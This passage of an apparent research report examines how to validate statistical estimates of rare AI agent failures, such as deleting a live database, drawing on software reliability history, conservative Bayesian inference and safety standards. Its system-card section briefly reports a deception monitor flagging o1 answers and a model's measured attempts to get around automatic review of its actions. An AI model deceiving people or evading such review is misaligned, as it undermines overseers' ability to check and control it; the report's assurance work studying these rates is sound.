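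Yang and colleagues obtained reference values by applying the sampler to five words in ten-token outputs from GPT-2 Small. They gave the sampler 38% more computing time than their own method, including training.

| Reference probability | Dorman and colleagues' sampler | Share of its texts with the word | Yang and colleagues' method | Share of its texts with the word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 6.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.10% | 6.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 62% |
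| 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 7.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.007% | 7.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 17% |
| 1.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 0 | 0 | 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 31% |
| 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 0 | 0 | 9.4 × 10⁻⁸ | 35% |
| 1.4 × 10⁻⁸ | 0 | 0 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁸ | 26% |

At 1.1 × 10⁻⁵, both methods' estimates were about 35% too low, so the size of the errors gave no sign that the sampler would get zero hits for a word six times rarer. Its hit counts made that result unsurprising, because in about 128,000 texts it had found roughly 130 hits for the most common word and only about nine for the next. This is why the third step of the ladder includes counting failures. The comparison is limited because it reports one estimate per word and Yang and colleagues didn't tune the rival sampler for each word.

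Reichherzer and colleagues' results on the CWEval coding tasks also cover a short range of failure rates, because the same failure became rarer as training continued. The table compares the reweighted estimates with the direct counts at an earlier and a later point in training, and gives the share of failures that the amplified samples covered.

| Task | Earlier rate | Estimate / count | Failures covered | Later rate | Estimate / count | Failures covered |
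|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resource exhaustion | 2.9 × 10⁻² | 1.02 | 99% | 1.9 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.08 | 97% |
| Weak keys | 7.2 × 10⁻³ | 0.94 | 100% | 9.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.80 | 94% |
| Signed tokens | 1.4 × 10⁻² | 1.28 | 82% | 1.1 × 10⁻³ | 4.56 | 61% |
| Encryption | 3.9 × 10⁻³ | 1.32 | 90% | 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.013 | 0% |
| YAML | 4.3 × 10⁻³ | 1.37 | 96% | 8.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.041 | 12% |

All five estimates were within 40% at the earlier point. At the later point, two were still within 25%, but the other three were wrong by factors of about 5, 77 and 24. Those three estimates were for the tasks where coverage fell most as the failure became rarer.

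The same change can happen below the last step of a ladder. Suppose an agent has a common failure route that training gradually removes, and a hidden route that the estimator always misses, with a constant probability of 9 × 10⁻⁸. The hidden route accounts for less than 1% of failures when the total failure probability is 10⁻³, 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵, so the estimator passes at every step. When the total falls to 10⁻⁷, the hidden route accounts for 90% of failures and the estimate is ten times too low.

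## How much validation does a claim about failure rates need?

A developer's claim that an agent deletes a live database in fewer than one task in a million has several parts, and different tests support different parts. The developer must have tested for the right event under the right conditions, the judge must recognise the failure, the estimator must work on this agent, the program must have run correctly, and the upper bound must hold despite random variation in the sample.

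| Part of the claim | How it can be false | Evidence that supports it | What the evidence leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event and conditions match real use | The agent later gets new tools or different tasks | Forecasts compared with counts after release | Changes since that comparison |
| The judge is right | It misses one kind of failure | Planted failures, human review of flagged runs | Kinds of failure that nobody planted |
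| The estimator works on this agent | The progress score overlooks a failure route | Brute-force tests, ladder tests, a second estimator | Routes that all of these miss |
| The run was correct | The program gives copies the wrong weights | Tasks with exact values, a rerun by another team | Errors that occur only with the real agent |
| The bound holds | The sample was unlucky or the interval too narrow | Repeated studies on tasks with exact values | Coverage on the agent itself |

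If each of the claim's five parts has a 1% chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false can be as high as 5%. A 95% upper bound can have a 5% chance of being false on its own, so a developer who wants 95% confidence in the whole claim needs a bound with a higher confidence level.

Even a claim that the run has only a 1% chance of being incorrect is ambitious. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) cites a check of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* that found errors in about 11% of statistical results, mostly from rounding and copying.

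The first row of the table is the hardest to support with statistics. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2025) names three ways assurance can fail: it can address the wrong risks, use inadequate techniques or communicate its claims badly. Testing an estimator helps only with the techniques. *Constructing Safety Cases for AI Systems* (2026) adds that older industries rely on stable designs and known failure modes, while an AI system's risks change with further training, the software around the model and the setting where people use it. A bound on an agent's failure rate may therefore no longer apply after any of these changes.

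### The number of test cases

To validate an upper bound, a tester needs many test cases. In each one, the tester runs the complete study on a task with a known failure rate and checks whether the reported bound is at least that rate. A case is a miss if the bound is below the known rate.

The arithmetic behind the rule of three gives the number of cases needed for 95% confidence if the bound holds in all of them. If the bound fails in some, the tester needs more cases.

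| Misses | Cases needed for a miss rate below 5% | Cases needed for a miss rate below 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 124 | 628 |

An accurate 95% bound will usually fail the 59-case test, because it misses 5% of the time by design and the chance of no misses in 59 cases is only about 1 in 20. A 99% bound passes 55% of the time and a 99.9% bound passes 94% of the time. A tester who hopes to pass should therefore report a stricter bound than the one the test is meant to support.

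Brute force takes too many runs for most of these cases. At a failure rate of 10⁻⁵, observing 100 failures for each of 59 references would take 590 million runs. Tasks whose failure rates are known exactly don't need those runs, but the tester still has to run 59 complete studies.

Published tests are much smaller than this. Reichherzer and colleagues tested 12 function-writing targets, and the 95% interval around the extrapolated estimate excluded the direct count for five of them. Four of the five estimates were too high, which is the safer direction, and one was too low. If the 12 targets were independent, one such underestimate in 12 would be consistent with a true underestimate rate as high as 34%.

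### Related cases and easy cases

Those 12 targets come from only five tasks, so they are not independent. The full set of 41 targets in the same paper comes from 19 tasks, and every target uses a version of Qwen3-8B. If something about that model suits the method, it improves all 41 results.

Survey statisticians have a rough correction for related cases. With n cases in groups of k, and a correlation of ρ between results in the same group, the cases are worth about

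n / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Take 300 cases, made up of 30 tasks for each of ten agents, with a correlation of 0.2. They are worth about 44 independent cases. If the bound holds in all of them, the tester can claim a miss rate below 6.6%, not below 1%. Adding more tasks for the same ten agents would barely help, because the value can never exceed 50 independent cases.

Representative cases are even harder to get. Testers choose cases because their failure rates are known, which favours failures that are common, simple or artificial. The failures of the agent of interest are none of these, or the tester would not need an estimator. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, describe the same problem for methods of writing software. If a method has succeeded in all n past projects, and nothing else is known about it, the chance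 that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, that leaves an 8% chance of failure. But the rule assumes that the next project resembles the previous ones, and Littlewood and Strigini point out that software engineers have no convincing measure of similarity. Testers of rare-event estimators also have no convincing way to measure how closely their test cases resemble the agent of interest.

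*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) shows that a long record of clean tests can reduce confidence in a piece of software. In its example, an assessor starts out 75% sure that a program fails at most once in 100,000 uses, but suspects that the test results may be correlated. As clean tests accumulate, the assessor's confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000 first rises and then falls. After enough tests, even a very good program should have failed at least once, so a perfect record suggests that the tests are too easy or that the judge is missing failures.

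For similar reasons, validation cases can raise confidence only so far. Suppose a tester is 70% sure that an estimator's bounds always hold. The tester gives a 20% chance to a flaw that the test cases would expose, and a 10% chance to a flaw they would miss because they are too easy. Even an unlimited number of cases in which the bounds hold would rule out only the first flaw, so confidence could not rise above 0.7/(0.7 + 0.1), or 87.5%. To raise it further, the tester needs harder cases, such as tasks with a planted failure route that skips the progress score.

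### Doubt about the estimator

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It usually makes a yes-or-no claim. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) recommends also giving the probability that the claim is true. For rare failures, this probability can matter more than the claimed bound on the failure rate.

Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, give a simple formula. If an assessor has a trust of t in a low bound q_L, and is sure that the failure rate is at most q_H even if the low bound is wrong, then

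expected failure rate ≤ t × q_L + (1 − t) × q_H.

Suppose the assessor has 95% trust in a splitting bound of 10⁻⁶, and a direct count supports a bound of 10⁻⁴ if splitting is wrong. The expected rate can then be as high as 0.95 × 10⁻⁶ + 0.05 × 10⁻⁴, or about 6 × 10⁻⁶. More than four fifths of this comes from the 5% chance that the splitting bound is wrong. Without any direct bound, q_H is 1 and the expected rate can be as high as 5%.

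Reducing the splitting bound tenfold, to 10⁻⁷, lowers the expected rate only from 6.0 to 5.1 millionths. Raising trust in the bound from 95% to 99% instead lowers the rate to 2.0 millionths. A limited budget is therefore usually better spent on validation and direct runs than on a more precise splitting estimate.

Ord and colleagues make the same argument about scientific estimates of catastrophes. If a report puts the risk at one in a billion, but there is a one in a thousand chance that its argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it is, the overall risk is about one in a million. A flaw could also mean that the true risk is lower than the report's estimate, but only by up to one in a billion, which is far less than the amount by which it could be higher.

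### Conservative Bayesian inference

The formula above assumes that the true rate is below the direct bound, but a 95% bound can be wrong. The formula also ignores some of the evidence. A direct bound of 10⁻⁴ requires about 30,000 runs without a failure, and those runs also make rates just below the bound, such as 9 × 10⁻⁵, unlikely.

Conservative Bayesian inference solves both problems. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) starts with an expert who will state only that the failure rate is at most y, with a doubt of x. Many prior distributions fit this statement, and the method uses the one that gives the highest expected failure rate after accounting for the test results.

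Before any runs, the worst distribution places the doubt at a rate of 1, so the expected rate is x + y − xy. After n clean runs, a rate of 1 is impossible. The worst distribution now places the doubt at a rate high enough to matter but low enough to have produced no failures, which is slightly above 1/n. For rare failures, the result simplifies to

expected failure rate ≤ y + c/n,

where c depends only on the doubt. It is 0.085 for 80% trust, 0.019 for 95% and 0.0037 for 99%. The table applies this to a splitting bound of 10⁻⁶.

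| Clean direct runs | 80% trust | 95% trust | 99% trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 8.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.7 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 30,000 | 3.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 300,000 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ |

The first thousand direct runs help most. But no number of clean runs brings the expected rate below the splitting bound y, so a developer who needs an expected rate below 10⁻⁶ must start with a splitting bound lower than that. With 95% trust in a splitting bound of 5 × 10⁻⁷, about 38,000 clean runs are enough. Showing the same limit with 95% confidence by counting alone takes three million clean runs.

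This saving depends entirely on the 95% trust, which has to come from evidence other than the clean runs. If we treat confidence as a degree of belief, 59 clean test cases support only about 90% trust. They leave a 5% chance that the miss rate is above 5%, with no limit on how high it could be. Even if the miss rate is lower, the next bound has up to a 5% chance of missing. Reaching 95% trust this way takes about 112 clean cases, all independent and representative.

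The worst case also depends on the question being asked. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, study the chance that the next m uses all succeed. Given 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most 10⁻⁶ and 30,000 runs without a failure, their formula gives at least a 35% chance that a million further tasks all succeed. Treating the expected failure rate of 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ as the true rate would give 20%. They also warn that small departures from independence between runs can have a large effect.

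Separate arguments for weaker bounds are valuable. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, notes that safety analyses often contain material that would be unnecessary if the main claim were certain, and that regulators are right to want it. This material limits the damage if the main claim is wrong. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2025), in *Doubt in Safety Claims is Inevitable*, find that even an argument for modest safety improves the bound during a system's early operation.

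### The dispute over very low failure rates

Software engineers had a version of this argument in the early 1990s, when the usual target for critical aircraft systems was less than one catastrophic failure in 10⁹ hours. Littlewood and Strigini calculated that if all we know about a program is that it has run for t hours without failing, it has an even chance of running for another t. An even chance of another 10⁹ hours without failure therefore requires 10⁹ hours of failure-free testing. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* uses a target failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour flight. At that rate, 10,000 copies running at once would take 114 years on average to produce the first failure.

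Neither paper gives a way to avoid direct testing. Littlewood and Strigini considered good development methods, mathematical proofs and models that combine the reliability of a system's parts. Each replaces test time with assumptions that need their own evidence, as do splitting and importance sampling. Littlewood and Strigini also suggest handling an assumption cautiously by counting the system as failing whenever the assumption is false, which corresponds to setting q_H to 1.

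But an agent is easier to test than a flight-control program. Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that receive inputs slowly and that testers can run much faster than real time. Agents partly fit this exception, because the claim is about failures per task rather than per hour and many copies can run in parallel. If each task takes ten minutes, three million tasks take 57 years if run one after another, but about two days on 10,000 copies. The obstacle for a limit of 10⁻⁶ is therefore cost rather than time. A limit of 10⁻⁹ would still take nearly six years. Butler and Finelli also note that checking an answer often takes longer than producing it, which is true of many agent tasks.

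Some engineers reject the whole approach. Daniels and Tudor (2022) argue in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* that software doesn't have a constant chance of failing. A program with a counter that overflows at 65,536 will work 65,535 times and then fail for certain. A program that mishandles 29 February can run for nearly four years without a fault. Any change to the software or its surroundings also means the test has to start over.

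The usual reply is that the statistics describe uncertainty about which inputs will arrive, not randomness in the program. This reply works for the counter only if the tests cover the states the program reaches in use. An agent that keeps notes between tasks has the same problem, because a thousand runs from a fresh start don't show how it behaves with a year of notes. The tester can include the notes in the stated conditions, but then has to sample realistic ones.

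The argument continued in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a 2025 discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers. One contributor concedes Phil Koopman's point that the assumption of unchanging conditions is normally wrong, but still finds the calculation useful because, if the evidence would be too weak even under perfect conditions, the claim is certainly too strong. The defence is persuasive, but it only justifies using the calculation to reject claims.

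### What other industries require

Safety standards differ on whether to accept estimated failure rates. IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics, has an advisory annex on statistical evidence for existing software. Daniels and Tudor report that the standard's strictest level for a system that acts on demand corresponds to a failure probability between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴. Claiming that level with 95% confidence takes 300,000 demands without a failure, or 460,000 for 99% confidence. The aviation standard DO-178C gives no method for predicting software failure rates because its writers did not consider the available methods trustworthy enough. It prescribes a development and checking process instead.

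According to Littlewood and Strigini, British nuclear guidance from the early 1990s did not let operators assume a failure probability below 10⁻⁴ for safety-critical software, however good the evidence. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues recount that the software that shuts down the Sizewell B reactor originally had to meet a limit of 10⁻⁴, but experts could not agree that the evidence supported it. A review of the whole plant then found that 10⁻³ was enough, partly because a simpler hardware system provided a second means of protection. Regulators accepted that figure, and later tests under realistic conditions supported it. Britain's 2006 nuclear safety principles require that a team independent of the supplier check the finished software and that the test programme be independently assessed.

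Agent developers can use the same design. Suppose a simple program outside the agent blocks dangerous deletions and misses at most one attempt in a thousand. To keep dangerous deletions below one task in a million, the agent then only has to attempt them in fewer than one task in a thousand. About 3,000 runs without an attempt support the agent's limit, and about 3,000 test attempts, all blocked, support the blocker's, each with 95% confidence. The test attempts must resemble those the agent would make in use, because an unusual attempt may be both the agent's most likely mistake and one the blocker misses.

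DNV, a company that certifies ships and industrial equipment, describes the conditions that an upper bound from importance sampling depends on in simulation tests in *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*. The simulator must reflect the real system well enough, the assumed operating conditions must be appropriate, and the statistical requirements must hold. DNV recommends stating these conditions openly so that others can challenge them. Its method also draws part of the sample from normal operation to protect the estimate if the search for risky situations misses some of them, but only that part of the sample can reveal a failure the search overlooks.

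### Near-zero rates in system cards

AI companies publish system cards, documents that describe a model's tests and risks. Reichherzer and colleagues mention two from OpenAI. In the card for o1, a 2024 model, OpenAI reports that a program monitoring for deception flagged 0.17% of answers to 100,000 artificial prompts. In the card for GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026, it reports that the model tried to get around an automatic review of its actions in 0.0% of samples, and states that the model made no such attempt.

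The o1 figure corresponds to about 170 flagged answers, so its 95% interval runs from about 0.15% to 0.20%. This interval covers only sampling error. If the monitor wrongly flags one honest answer in a thousand, about 100 of the 170 are false alarms.

A figure of 0.0% means little without the number of samples. If a model makes no attempts in 1,000 samples, the upper bound on its true rate is 0.3%, compared with 0.003% for no attempts in 100,000. Rounding adds ambiguity, because any share below 0.05%, such as one in 2,500, also appears as 0.0%. The statement that GPT-6 Astra made no attempt shows that its figure wasn't rounded down, but its true rate could still be above zero.

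A more informative entry would give the number of runs and failures, the source of the tasks, the judge's error rates and the upper bound, so that readers can decide how much to trust the claim. If the developer used a rare-event estimator, the entry should report its result separately from the direct count. For example, an entry could report no deletions in 38,000 runs on tasks from the previous month, which gives an upper bound of 8 × 10⁻⁵, and then separately report a splitting bound of 5 × 10⁻⁷ from a method whose bounds held in all 112 test cases on six other agents.

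### Evidence for three uses

How much validation an estimate needs depends on what someone will do with it. The scale below is this report's synthesis of the results above, not an established standard.

| Use | Evidence needed | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Finding failures | A person confirms each failure, and the tester checks that the unmodified agent can produce it | Finding none proves little |
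| Comparing two versions | The estimator has similar errors at both failure rates, and the difference exceeds the variation between repeated runs | The new version fails in ways that the estimator misses |
| Supporting a limit of 10⁻⁶ | About 112 varied test cases without a miss, a ladder test, a second estimator with other assumptions, a bound of half the limit, about 38,000 clean direct runs and a check by another team | All the methods miss the same route, or conditions change after release |

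An estimator that is wrong by a factor of 1,000 can still help find failures. Splitting is particularly convenient for this because the original agent produces every step of each failing run. With importance sampling, the tester should also calculate how likely the original agent is to produce each failure, since a heavily modified agent can fail in ways the original almost never would.

When a tester compares two versions, an error in the estimates cancels out only if it affects both equally. In Reichherzer and colleagues' encryption task, direct counts show that failures became about 33 times rarer between the earlier and later points in training. The reweighted estimates would have shown them becoming about 3,300 times rarer, because the later failures were of kinds that amplification didn't produce. A tester can guard against this by directly counting and reading failures in the version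 that fails more often, to see whether the estimator finds the same kinds.

The 95% in the last row is an opinion, because nobody can measure trust in an estimator. But a developer who reports only the splitting bound is in effect assuming 100% trust. Showing the result for several levels of trust, as in the table of clean runs above, is more honest. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini also suggest studying how often past safety claims turned out to be wrong, and by how much. No such record exists yet for rare-event estimators on agents.

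Daniels and Tudor's criticism also applies. They would probably say that 112 artificial test cases give a false impression of precision about an agent that resembles none of them. The direct runs partly answer this because they test the agent itself and limit the error in the estimate if the test cases are misleading. With only 80% trust, the same splitting bound and 38,000 clean runs would still give an expected rate of about 2.7 × 10⁻⁶.

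Developers can also game a fixed number of test cases by trying several estimators. If a developer tries ten estimators, each with a true miss rate of 5%, on 59 test cases each, there is a 39% chance that at least one will have no misses. The developer should therefore choose the estimator before testing, and someone else should hold the answers to the test cases.

The scale may also be too expensive for products that change every few weeks. If developers had to collect all the evidence again for each update, they might stop estimating rare failures. They can reuse the test cases that validate the estimator when the method stays the same and the new agent is similar, but not the direct runs, which are evidence about only one version. Rerunning 38,000 tasks for each release would be expensive for a small company, but not for one whose agents do that many in an hour.
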